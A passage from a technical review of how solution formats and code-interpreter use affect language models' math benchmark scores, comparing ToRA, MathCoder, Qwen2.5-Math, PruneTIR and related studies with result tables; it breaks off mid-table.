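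Later models trained on written solutions caught up with ToRA without using tools. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that reached 82.6% on GSM8K and 40.6% on MATH after fine-tuning on about a million synthetic examples. ToRA-7B, which started from the same model, scored 68.8% and 40.1%. The revised 70-billion-parameter WizardMath, still built on Llama 2 and writing its solutions in prose, scored 92.8% and 58.6%, nine points above ToRA-70B on MATH.

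So the 22.7% of 2023 was far below what Llama 2 could reach by training on written solutions. These later results don't show that the format is irrelevant, because a model trained on as many trajectories might have scored higher still. Gou and colleagues compared the formats under more closely matched conditions, and the model trained on trajectories scored higher.

The 2023 scores also say little about the value of repeated interaction, since ToRA seldom used more than one round.

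### Gains by subject

Gou and colleagues broke the MATH results down by subject. They report an overall score of 24.1% for WizardMath-70B, slightly above the published 22.7%, perhaps because they graded its answers differently. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the gain as a share of the problems WizardMath got wrong.

| Subject | WizardMath-70B | ToRA-70B | Gain in points | Gain as a share of WizardMath's failures |
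|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 35.0 | 66.6 | 31.6 | 49% |
| Number theory | 16.5 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 46% |
| Prealgebra | 42.7 | 64.9 | 22.2 | 39% |
| Intermediate algebra | 9.1 | 37.1 | 28.0 | 31% |
| Counting and probability | 19.2 | 40.3 | 21.1 | 26% |
| Precalculus | 13.4 | 30.4 | 17.0 | 20% |
| Geometry | 16.9 | 30.1 | 13.2 | 16% |

Gou and colleagues put the advantage in algebra and number theory at around 45 points. That figure holds only for the 7B and 13B models, where ToRA-Code also had the benefit of starting from Code Llama. When both models start from Llama 2, the gains are smaller but follow much the same pattern.

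The pattern fits what an interpreter does well. Many algebra problems can be reduced to an equation that a symbolic solver can handle, and many number theory problems can be solved by brute force. For example, one MATH test problem is to count the whole numbers n from 1 to 1000 for which n/1375 has a terminating decimal. A program can test all 1000 values, whereas a person would notice that 1375 = 11 × 125, conclude that n must be a multiple of 11, and count 90 of them.

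Code has fewer such uses in geometry. ToRA's geometry programs mostly did exact arithmetic with fractions and made little use of other libraries. MathCoder was also weak in geometry, especially on the harder problems, and Wang and colleagues concluded that code matters more for problems that need a lot of computation. The training data may also be partly responsible. GPT-4 had solved a much smaller share of the training questions in geometry than in algebra, so ToRA had fewer geometry solutions to learn from.

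### What went wrong in ToRA's failures

To see which problems remained, Gou and colleagues read 100 ToRA trajectories from the MATH test set, which they described as randomly selected, and sorted them by type of error. All 100 must have counted as failures, because the eight categories add up to 100% and none is for solutions that the grader accepted.

The percentages are shares of failures, not of all problems. Reasoning errors made up 38% of failures, which would be roughly 19% of all problems for a model that fails about half the test, as ToRA-70B does. The sample is small, so the 38% could be off by nearly ten points in either direction.

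In one of these errors, the task was to find the smallest multiple of 13 greater than 500, which is 507. ToRA's program returned 513, which is 500 + 13 but not a multiple of 13. The interpreter ran the code as written and raised no error, so the output gave no sign of the mistake.

Misread diagrams accounted for another 21%. MATH supplies its diagrams as text in a drawing language called Asymptote, so a model has to work out the picture from drawing commands, and running Python does not help much with that.

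A further 28% involved the tools: 10% were unsuitable uses of a library, 9% were syntax errors and 9% were programs that crashed, all after any retries had failed. A model that writes only prose cannot make these errors, although it might have failed on the same problems for other reasons.

Invented numbers or answers accounted for 5%. In one case, the problem gave the first three terms of a sequence formed by multiplying the matching terms of two arithmetic sequences. ToRA's program used the first term, 1440, as the start of one arithmetic sequence and invented the other starting value and both differences. Another 3% were problems that could not be turned into a program and for which the written reasoning was also wrong. The last 5% were correct answers that the automatic grader failed to recognise. If that rate holds generally, ToRA-70B's true accuracy on MATH was about 2.5 points higher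 than its published score.

None of the eight categories covers arithmetic errors, as expected when Python does the calculations. Without a similar count for WizardMath, however, there is no way to tell how many such errors the interpreter removed.

### One model with and without tools

Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models that Alibaba released in September 2024, allows a cleaner comparison. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report fine-tuning each model on written solutions and tool trajectories together, then applying reinforcement learning. They tested each finished model with and without tools, so both scores come from the same starting model and training. Each cell below gives accuracy without tools, then with them. OlympiadBench is a set of harder competition problems.

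| Size | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 84.8 → 83.7 | 75.8 → 79.9 | 38.1 → 49.2 |
| 7B | 95.2 → 94.6 | 83.6 → 85.2 | 41.6 → 55.6 |
| 72B | 95.9 → 95.8 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 49.0 → 60.6 |

On MATH the tools add between 1.6 and 4.1 points, far less than the 27 points that separated ToRA-70B from WizardMath-70B. On GSM8K they add nothing. The gains are small partly because these models leave less room for improvement. Even the smallest, working in prose, beats ToRA-70B on MATH by 26 points. On OlympiadBench, where there is more room, the tools add 11 to 14 points.

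The advantage did not carry over to Chinese. Across three Chinese test sets and three model sizes, the score with tools was lower in eight of nine comparisons, usually by a small margin. Yang and colleagues did not explain this. The training data may be the reason, since the Chinese problems chosen for tool use were 75,000 machine translations, while the written solutions included 500,000 Chinese examples.

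Every Qwen2.5-Math model was trained on both formats, so these figures measure what each model gains from using tools at test time. They cannot show how a model trained on only one format would have performed.

Yang and colleagues also found that many MATH training problems closely resemble test problems. For example, the test question about n/1375 also appears in the training set with 1400 in place of 1375. They removed such near-duplicates from their own training data. ToRA, MathCoder and WizardMath all used the MATH training set, so similar near-duplicates may have raised their scores.

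### GSM8K and MATH in 2026

Leading models passed 90% on both GSM8K and MATH between 2020 and 2025, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a "saturated legacy benchmark". On MATH-500, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) puts the top models between 98.2% and 99.2%. That one-point spread amounts to five problems, while the estimated standard error of the difference between two models is about 3.4 points. An improvement the size of the one Qwen2.5-Math-72B gained from tools on MATH would be undetectable on MATH-500.

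Some developers have stopped reporting these scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published MATH-500 result for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and notes that a developer may omit a benchmark because of saturation, cost, or positioning.

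## Experiments that change only the form of the solution

Comparisons between finished systems cannot isolate the effect of the solution format, because the systems differ in too many other ways. Several groups have instead kept the training problems and the starting model the same and changed only the solutions. Even then, the number of tokens per example tends to change with the format, and this affects how much text the model learns from and how much computation it does before it answers. Access to an interpreter also tends to change, because only models trained on code can use one at test time.

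### Answers with and without steps

The simplest change is to delete the steps. When Cobbe and colleagues did this on GSM8K, the accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter model fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The change also made the examples much shorter and left the model unable to use its calculator, because a bare answer contains no calculations for the calculator to complete. The missing calculator may explain part of the 15.4-point drop.

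Hendrycks and colleagues got a different result on MATH. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on an equal mix of problems followed by the answer alone and problems followed by a full solution. The wording of the prompt determined which the model would write. It solved 6.9% of the test problems when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on answers only, solved 6.3%.

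Accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when the model wrote full solutions at test time. The drop amounts to 80 of the 5,000 test problems, more than chance would readily explain, but the software also searched through fewer candidate outputs in that case. When the model answered directly, it scored 6.9% with training on solutions and 6.3% without. That difference is only 30 problems, and its standard error is about half a point, so it may be noise.

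Cobbe and colleagues compared a model that was trained on and wrote full solutions with one that was trained on and wrote only answers, and found that including the steps quadrupled accuracy on GSM8K. The nearest equivalent comparison on MATH, from another paper, found the opposite effect, with accuracy slightly lower with steps (5.3%) than without them (6.3%).

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an early mistake leads to more mistakes later in the solution. If so, writing out steps helps only a model that gets most of them right. GSM8K solutions take a few elementary operations, and Cobbe and colleagues' model had a calculator for those. MATH solutions need competition algebra and geometry, which GPT-2 could imitate in style but seldom carry out. It also had trouble using correct steps. A 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 that was given the whole human solution except the final answer still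 got only about 40% of the answers right, though not every answer follows immediately from the line before it.

A more recent experiment provides evidence against model size as the explanation for the disagreement, although Cobbe and colleagues' model was four times as large. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with about 0.1 billion parameters, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They used 385,000 grade-school problems that GPT-4 had helped generate from the GSM8K training set, with solutions in three forms. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test, in percent.

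| Training solutions | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.1 | 30.9 |
| Steps in words | 34.8 | 54.1 |
| Steps as bare equations | 44.1 | 61.6 |

Even this tiny model gained 25 points from training on step-by-step solutions, without a calculator. Problem difficulty and the number of training examples therefore seem to matter more than model size. Hendrycks and colleagues had only 7,500 training problems, all much harder.

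The equations also lead to higher scores than the worded steps, although they are shorter. Based on the compression rates that Shen and colleagues report, the equations take about 25 tokens per problem and the worded steps about 62. They attribute the worded steps' lower score to the additional words. This suggests that longer examples are not automatically better, at least when the extra tokens add no calculation.

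Shen and colleagues' own method lets a model learn from written steps without having to write them out when it answers. The model trains on the written steps, but it also learns to answer after producing six internal vectors instead of text. Training moves its internal state just before the answer closer to the state it reaches after reading the correct steps. GPT-2 scored 43.7% this way, almost as much as with written equations, and Llama scored 55.6%. The model kept most of the benefit of the steps without writing them out, but it still needed some computation between the question and the answer.

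Other recent work supports the idea that the difficulty lies in writing good steps rather than in using them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a model with different amounts of post-training. Only the fully trained version gained significantly from writing steps, although its gain was not significantly larger than that of the version with supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers then gave each version steps that another had written. All three used steps from the same source about equally well, and all three did better with steps from the fully trained version.

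In *ThinkTuning* (2025), fine-tuning a Llama 3.2 model on the solutions that come with GSM8K lowered its accuracy on that benchmark by around 8%. Fine-tuning on reasoning that the model had generated itself raised accuracy from about 71% to 73.5%. Both sets of solutions were in prose and covered the same training problems. The researchers suspect that the terse, highly structured human solutions conflict with the way the model already reasons. The result of comparing prose with code can therefore depend on whether the prose solutions were written by humans or by the model.

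### Written solutions, programs and trajectories

To compare solution formats for ToRA, Gou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on equal amounts of MATH data, presented as written solutions, single programs or tool trajectories. They left out output space shaping, the stage that adds solutions sampled from earlier models. Training on trajectories gave scores 29.0 points higher than training on written solutions and 6.7 points higher than training on single programs.

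Programs that run once beat prose solutions by 22.3 points, more than three quarters of the gain that trajectories made over prose. With GPT-4, which Gou and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning, programs accounted for about half of the gain. Its accuracy was 42.5% with prose, 51.8% with programs and 61.6% with trajectories.

The 6.7-point difference is the better measure of what interleaving adds, because both models in that comparison had an interpreter, while only one did in the comparison with prose. The description of the experiment gives no token counts for the three formats and does not identify who wrote the written solutions. Gou and colleagues used the human solutions that come with MATH for their main written-solution baseline. If they did the same here, they compared human prose with GPT-4's trajectories.

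They also trained program-only models at four sizes, starting from Code Llama for the three smaller models and Llama 2 for the largest. The table gives accuracy on MATH, in percent.

| Size | Trajectories with shaping | Trajectories without shaping | Programs only | Unshaped trajectories minus programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44.6 | 40.2 | 36.8 | 3.4 |
| 13B | 48.1 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| 34B | 50.8 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 5.5 |
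| 70B | 49.7 | 47.3 | 41.5 | 5.8 |

Gou and colleagues compare the program-only models with the finished ToRA models and report an advantage of 7.8 to 8.9 points for trajectories. They do not state whether the program-only models also had shaping. If they did not, the reported advantage includes the benefit of extra training data, and the advantage from the format alone is the 3.4 to 5.8 points in the last column. The separate experiment's result of 6.7 points falls between the two ranges and does not show which is correct, so the lower range is safer to use.

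The advantage also varies widely by subject. In precalculus, unshaped trajectories beat programs by 10 to 14 points at every size. In counting and probability, the difference ranged from 2.6 points in favour of trajectories to 1.2 points in favour of programs. Precalculus answers often need a final adjustment, like the angle in the spherical coordinates problem, which may explain some of the pattern.

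### Three ways to write the same program

ToRA's program-only format removes the prose around the code, but code can also contain words. *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (Jie, Luong and colleagues, 2023) tested how much those words matter. It compared written solutions with three styles of program, each in Python and in Wolfram Language, which is used in the mathematics software Mathematica.

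One of their problems involves three people, a, b and c, where a is two years older than b. A self-describing program puts the wording of the problem into its variable names:

```python
a_two_years_older_than_b = sympy.Eq(a, b + 2)
```

A comment-describing program uses abstract names and explains them in comments:

```python
v4 = sympy.Eq(v1, v2 + 2)  # a is two years older than b
```

A non-describing program is the same code with the comments deleted.

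Jie and colleagues made sure every format covered the same questions. They wrote 20 examples by hand and had GPT-3.5 produce the rest, giving it the five most similar finished examples each time. They ran the programs, kept those with correct answers, repeated the process three to five times, and then corrected the remaining failures by hand. ToRA's corpus, by contrast, omits the questions that GPT-4 never solved.

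They then fine-tuned two sizes of Galactica, a language model that Meta had trained on scientific text. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, on the multiple-choice set MathQA and on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems with small variations. They tested each model on the dataset they had fine-tuned it on.

| Solution format | 6.7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Written solution | 41.0 / 58.7 / 53.8 | 57.4 / 66.6 / 70.1 |
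| Python, non-describing | 56.3 / 64.4 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 66.0 / 73.9 |
| Python, comment-describing | 56.5 / 64.7 / 62.3 | 68.7 / 67.2 / 78.2 |
| Python, self-describing | 57.1 / 64.8 / 69.3 | 68.3 / 67.2 / 80.4 |
| Wolfram, non-describing | 53.4 / 63.0 / 58.6 | 62.2 / 64.9 / 73.1 |
| Wolfram, comment-describing | 57.0 / 63.1 / 64.0 | 66.7 / 65.0 / 75.9 |
| Wolfram, self-describing | 50.2 / 62.5 / 65.5 | 62.6 / 64.3 / 73.9 |

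On GSM8K, self-describing Python programs scored 16.1 points higher than written solutions with the smaller model and 10.9 points higher with the larger one. Jie and colleagues conclude that programs consistently outperform prose, but on MathQA the larger model did better with written solutions than with four of the six program formats. MathQA's multiple-choice format probably contributes to this result. About a third of the self-describing and comment-describing Wolfram programs produced no valid option, whereas a written solution nearly always ends in a letter and can be correct by chance.

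Again, only the programs use an interpreter, and results from Jie and colleagues give some evidence of how much this matters. They sampled 100 solutions per GSM8K problem from each model. At 6.7 billion parameters, only 41.5% of the written solutions were correct, compared with 56.7% of the self-describing Python programs. Yet the written solutions included at least one correct answer for 86.9% of problems, slightly more than the 83.6% for the programs. Jie and colleagues attribute the prose model's inconsistency to arithmetic, which models of this size do poorly without a computational engine.

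Comparing programs with and without comments avoids the interpreter problem, because the code and its output are the same in both. Comments raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 5.4 points and by 2.4 on average. Each comment comes after the code on its line, so it can help the model write later lines but not that one. The commented examples also contain more tokens, so the gain could come from the extra text as well as from what the comments say.

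The choice of language mattered about as much. Python beat Wolfram in 16 of the 18 comparisons between programs of the same style. Wolfram led in the other two, which compared comment-describing programs at 6.7 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP.

 

The formats also fail on different problems. When Jie and colleagues chose each GSM8K answer by a vote over 100 solutions in a mixture of prose and two Wolfram styles, the larger model reached 77.5%, compared with 69.8% for the best single format in the mixture. MAmmoTH uses the same idea by training on both prose and programs.

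Another way to deal with the interpreter is to remove it from the test. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) describes rewriting records of tool calls as ordinary prose and fine-tuning smaller models on the result. The fine-tuned models then solve new problems without tools.

### Adding steps to existing solutions

Written solutions can also vary in detail. In *MathFimer*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) inserted extra steps into existing solutions and retrained models on the longer versions. The original and longer solutions are both prose, so neither uses a code interpreter.

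Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to write the new steps. They took 853,000 worked problems, removed one random step from each solution, and did this three times to get 2.5 million examples. The model, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, learned to supply the missing step from the problem and the steps on either side. They then ran it between every pair of consecutive steps in other datasets, keeping all the original steps and discarding an insertion if it nearly repeated the step after it.

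The process can be repeated on its own output. The table follows Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the combined GSM8K and MATH training sets.

| Rounds of insertion | Tokens per example | Steps per example | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 254 | 5.1 | 67.6 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 351 | 9.6 | 73.2 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 846 | 33.8 | 78.7 | 25.5 |

Three rounds added 11 points on GSM8K and 7 on MATH, but they also more than tripled the length of the examples. Yan and colleagues did not include a control with equally long examples, so the gains could come partly from training on more text, or from writing longer solutions at test time.

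Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the quality of the insertions also mattered. When Yan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter gap-filler on a weaker dataset, its insertions left GSM8K accuracy at 67.0%, slightly below the original. Insertions from the same model trained on the better dataset raised accuracy to 73.1%. Removing the 10% of inserted steps that a separate grading model scored lowest raised it to 74.1%, even though this made the examples shorter. Removing 30% lowered it to 72.4%.

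The new steps might also help by passing on knowledge from a stronger model. To test this, Yan and colleagues first replaced the original solutions with ones written by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised Llama's MATH score from 18.3% to 29.3%. Inserting steps then added another 3.3 points, less than a third of the gain from replacing the solutions. Some of ToRA's 29.0-point lead over written solutions may also reflect who wrote the examples.

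Across five datasets and four starting models, one round of insertion raised the average score over four benchmarks in 18 of 20 cases. Some of the individual gains are hard to interpret. For example, after training on the original version of one dataset, MetaMathQA, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math scored 57.7% on MATH, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.2%. Yan and colleagues averaged scores over 16 attempts per question, which reduces the noise in testing but not the variation between training runs.

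Fine-tuning on shorter solutions can reduce the number of steps a model writes without lowering its accuracy. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) prunes solutions to the steps that the answer depends on. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on 1,229 pruned examples cut its average solution on MATH-500 from 77.2 steps to 33.1, while accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. The increase is only nine problems, too few to establish an improvement.

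The two results are compatible because they start from solutions of very different lengths. The GSM8K and MATH examples that benefited from insertion had about five steps each, while the reasoning model was already writing 77 steps. Yan and colleagues expect their method to offer little for long reasoning traces that are already detailed.

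## Which parts of a tool trajectory raise accuracy

When Gou and colleagues changed little besides the format, trajectories beat single programs on MATH by a few points. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of a trajectory's several features. An interpreter runs the code, the training loss excludes the output, the examples may show several ways to reach the same answer, and the model can go through more than one round. Researchers have varied most of these separately, and the effects differ greatly in size.

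### Running the code

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on their 80,000 MathCoder examples. The released version, MathCoder, was trained with the interpreter's outputs masked from the loss. The other version had those outputs in its loss, so it also learned to predict what a program would print. The team tested this second version with an interpreter and then without one, so that it had to generate every output itself. The test sets included Mathematics, which covers a range of school topics, and SimulEq, which has word problems that lead to simultaneous equations.

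| Test set | Model guesses the outputs | Interpreter runs the code | Interpreter runs the code, outputs masked in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.1 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| MATH | 16.9 | 45.9 | 45.2 |
| SVAMP | 69.6 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| Mathematics | 20.6 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| SimulEq | 14.2 | 63.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 35.1 | 69.1 | 70.2 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the labels of the first two conditions. The table and the paper's conclusion agree that execution helps.)

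Running the code raises accuracy by 34 points on average. The gain is 53.6 points on Mathematics but only 12.3 on SVAMP, where the sums are easy enough to guess.

Both scores behind the 34-point gap come from the same model, and the lower one was measured without a tool the model was trained to use. The gap therefore doesn't measure the advantage of trajectories over one-pass solutions. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, some friends spend half their money plus $50 in one city, then half of what is left plus $20 in the next, and end up with $40. The trajectory sets up an equation for the starting amount and calls a solver, which returns 340. Without the interpreter, the model has to write "340" immediately after the code, whereas a model trained on written solutions would first write x/4 − 45 = 40 and x/4 = 85. In every round, the model has to guess the code's output without intermediate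 steps, much as a model trained only on answers has to guess the answer.

With guessed outputs instead of real execution, the 34-billion-parameter MathCoder solves 54.1% of GSM8K, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter WizardMath, which has no tool. The experiment shows that MathCoder depends on real execution, but not how well the same model would have done if it had learned to work without execution.

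### Masking the outputs

Masking the outputs in training raises average accuracy by another 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their idea that a model learns better when training focuses on the mathematics, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy rose on four test sets but fell on MATH, by far the larger of the two main benchmarks. The masked model solved about 24 more problems on GSM8K and 35 fewer on MATH. With one training run per condition, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

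Masking has nevertheless become standard. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as an important detail in training tool-using models. It may matter more when models are trained by reward. *Tool-Star* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reward to use a search engine and a code interpreter. When its developers removed the mask, the reward quickly collapsed to its minimum. Earlier work with a single tool had found no such collapse, and the developers suspect that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

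### Varied and corrected examples

ToRA's output space shaping stage, which adds sampled and corrected trajectories to GPT-4's originals, has a larger measured effect. Gou and colleagues report average gains of 3.4 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH. The MATH gain shrinks with model size, from 4.4 points at 7 billion parameters to 2.4 at 70 billion.

Gou and colleagues argue that shaping raises accuracy because seeing several valid solutions makes a model more flexible. Another possible explanation is that shaping enlarges the training set from 16,000 examples to 69,000, with much of the new material coming from models bigger than the student. The 7-billion-parameter model learns from trajectories that the 34-billion-parameter model sampled or corrected, which may be why small models gain most. But larger teachers can't explain all of the improvement, since the 34-billion-parameter model gained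 3.4 points without one in this stage.

Another comparison held the amount of data constant, with at most four trajectories added per question. Adding only sampled trajectories raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, while mixing in corrected ones raised it by as much as 4.5 points. Corrected trajectories thus seem to help more than additional samples of what the models could already do, although the teacher's greater ability may again account for part of the difference.

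Shaping helps more on some problems than on others. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 to 5.7 points at each of the three harder levels of MATH but brought no significant improvement at the two easier ones. Since the model's overall gain was 3.5 points, its accuracy on the easier levels must have dropped by about two points. Shaping also helped little on counting and probability, where the smallest model did slightly worse.

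How trajectories are produced may matter more than how many there are. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares models fine-tuned on two sets of examples. The first set came from ReTool, an earlier project that took long written solutions and replaced some of the calculations with code and its output. For the second set, a model worked through each problem with a tool from start to finish. The test was the 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition with 30 problems a year, and scores were averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 3.7% after fine-tuning on the first set and 29.8% after fine-tuning on the second. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 5.2% and 18.2%, respectively.

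Yu and colleagues argue that stitched examples are poor at teaching a model how, when and why to call a tool, and what to do next, because the surrounding prose comes from a solution that never needed one. Real trajectories include the analysis before a call, checks on the result and changes of plan after a failure. This is plausible, but the two datasets came from separate projects and differ in more than stitching, so stitching alone probably doesn't explain the whole 26-point gap for the Qwen3 model.

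### One round or many

None of these results requires more than one round of tool use, and ToRA averaged 1.02 rounds per problem. If nearly every problem took at least one round, about 2% took a second. That share may have been somewhat higher on MATH than on the easier test sets. In Gou and colleagues' sample of 100 failures on MATH, 18 involved code errors that they say remained after further attempts, which would mean that about 9% of all MATH problems took a second round. Those attempts failed, so they did not raise the score.

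ToRA's lead over single programs must therefore come mostly from two parts of a single round, the reasoning before the program and the text after it that turns the output into an answer.

Older evidence for repeated tool use comes from prompting. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on MATH problems with instructions to use no code, use code once, or work as usual. Allowing one program raised accuracy by 6.9 points over using no code. With no restriction, the model ran code several times per problem and did better still, especially on the harder levels. Prompting it to verify its answer with code raised both code use and accuracy at all five difficulty levels.

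These instructions share a weakness with the MathCoder experiment because both keep a model from working as it normally does. A similar doubt applies to *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), which reports that two prompted models gained 21% and 15% when they could take up to ten turns instead of two. A two-turn limit cuts off some solutions before they are finished. The gain therefore shows that those models needed more turns, but it doesn't show that a model with enough turns should be pushed to use more of them.

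Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tested the second possibility. They gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter and trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 competition problems. By default, the model did most of its reasoning in text and called the interpreter late, to finish or check a calculation. Lin and Xu suspected that earlier calls would increase exploration, so they changed the training to favour them.

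Lin and Xu's method samples eight solutions to each problem and gives each an "advantage", which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. At first, they added a bonus for early code directly to the reward, and training collapsed. When all eight solutions were right, subtracting the average cancelled the reward for correctness and left only the bonus, so training penalized roughly half of the correct solutions for calling code later than the others.

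They then left the reward alone and adjusted the advantage of each correct solution that contained code:

A = A_c + clip(δ(p − p̄)/L̄, −kA_c, kA_c).

A_c is the advantage from correctness, p is the position of the first code call, p̄ is the average position among the correct solutions with code, and L̄ is their average length. δ is negative, so an early call raises the advantage. The clip function limits the adjustment to a fraction k of A_c. For example, if four of the eight solutions are correct, each of them has an A_c of 1. If p̄ is 4,000 tokens, L̄ is 8,000, δ is −2 and k is 0.7, a correct solution that first calls code at token 1,000 has an adjustment of 0.75, which is clipped to 0.7, so its advantage is 1.7. If the first call comes at token 6,000, the adjustment is −0.5 and the advantage is 0.5, so the solution still counts as good. If all eight are correct, A_c is zero and so is the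 adjustment.

After retraining, the model called code earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, the first call moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, and the average number of rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the last problem of the set, the ordinary model skipped code in four of 16 attempts and made a median of two calls. The retrained model used code in all 16 attempts, with a median of 13 calls, and made more than 20 calls in a quarter of them. Lin and Xu read many of the solutions and found no pointless code inserted to earn the bonus.

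Accuracy on AIME 2025, however, did not change by a statistically detectable amount. The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a small benefit could easily go undetected. The result is still evidence against a large benefit from more than doubling the number of rounds. Yu and colleagues report that a deliberate style with fewer tool calls works better than frequent calling.

Feedback can still make a difference on individual problems even when the average doesn't show it. ToRA needed its second round to solve the problem about two squares that differ by 133. In an example from Lin and Xu, the model looks for the largest λ such that, for all positive p, q, r and s, at least one of the cubics pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s and qz³ + 2pz² + 2sz + r has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. Setting all four numbers to 1 gives a ratio |b|/|a| of √3. The model then uses Python to compute roots for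 three other choices, finds much larger ratios each time, and switches from searching for a counterexample to proving that √3 is the answer.

The answer is right, but the proof is wrong. It concludes that every non-real root has a ratio above √3, but z³ + 3z² + 4z + 2, a cubic of the required form, has the roots −1 ± i, whose ratio is 1. A correct proof has to use both cubics together. The feedback helped the model settle on the right number, but the false step went undetected in the later rounds.

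### Failed calls that stay in view

More rounds also give code more chances to fail, and the error messages stay in the model's context. *PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B solved AIME 2024 problems, solutions with a correct answer contained 2.0 failed calls on average, and those with a wrong answer contained 14.6. Hard problems could cause both the failed calls and the wrong answers, so these counts alone don't prove that errors mislead the model.

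Individual cases suggest that repeated errors can keep the model from solving a problem. On a problem about where two graphs cross, the model hit repeated errors, stopped analysing the functions, and settled on 16 intersections by appeal to symmetry, when there are 385. In other attempts it kept trying to fix the same program until it reached the limit of 50 turns.

PruneTIR intervenes while the model is solving a problem and requires no further training. When the model fixes an error, PruneTIR deletes the failed calls and keeps the one that worked. If the error remains after two more turns, PruneTIR goes back to the point before the error and has the model try again. After two such restarts in a row, it tells the model to reason without tools for a while. The table shows results as these measures are added one at a time. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 harder problems.

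| Qwen3-8B with an interpreter | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.1 | 51.9 | 31.0 |
| Delete failed calls after a fix | 64.5 | 52.9 | 31.9 |
| Also restart when stuck | 69.6 | 58.8 | 35.5 |
| Also suspend the tool after repeated restarts | 72.7 | 60.9 | 35.4 |

The second row is the best test of whether old errors do harm, because it changes only what the model can still read. This change adds 0.9 to 2.4 points. Most of the improvement comes from restarting, which gives the model a new attempt as well as a cleaner text.

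New attempts require extra computation, and PruneTIR used about 1.38 times as many tokens as the unmodified model. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with a majority vote over three complete solutions, which uses even more tokens. The vote scored 73.3%, 56.7% and 35.0% on the three sets, so PruneTIR was clearly ahead only on AIME 2025.

Removing errors might also produce better training examples. ToRA discarded every GPT-4 trajectory with a crash in it for this reason, but did not measure the effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 of its own pruned trajectories with correct answers. Without any pruning at test time, accuracy rose to 68.4% on AIME 2024, 55.9% on AIME 2025 and 35.5% on BeyondAIME, while the average number of calls on AIME 2024 fell from 7.7 to 2.6. They did not train a second copy on unpruned trajectories, so some of the gain may come from practice on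 correct solutions.

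## Accuracy on problems unlike the training set

ToRA and MathCoder were trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, so they could do well on the test problems partly by learning patterns specific to those datasets, such as the situations described and the form of the answers. Both teams therefore added out-of-domain tests.

### ToRA on eight other test sets

Gou and colleagues used eight such sets. GSM-Hard is the GSM8K test set with larger numbers. SVAMP and ASDiv contain short word problems. Four small sets of elementary arithmetic problems are reported as a single average under the name MAWPS. TabMWP contains questions about tables. One question gives a stem-and-leaf plot of the weights that a PE class lifted and asks how many people lifted at least 28 pounds, so the model has to work out the weights from the layout before it can count them.

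| Size | Model | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | TabMWP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Llama 2, prompted for prose | 7.8 | 38.0 | 31.1 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| 7B | Llama 2, fine-tuned on human solutions | 16.1 | 31.9 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 60.0 |
| 7B | WizardMath | 20.6 | 57.3 | 38.1 | 59.1 | 73.7 |
| 7B | Code Llama, prompted for programs | 33.6 | 59.0 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| 7B | ToRA | 54.6 | 68.2 | 42.4 | 73.9 | 88.8 |
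| 7B | ToRA-Code | 56.0 | 70.4 | 51.6 | 78.7 | 91.3 |
| 13B | Llama 2, prompted for prose | 13.6 | 43.1 | 39.5 | 56.3 | 70.4 |
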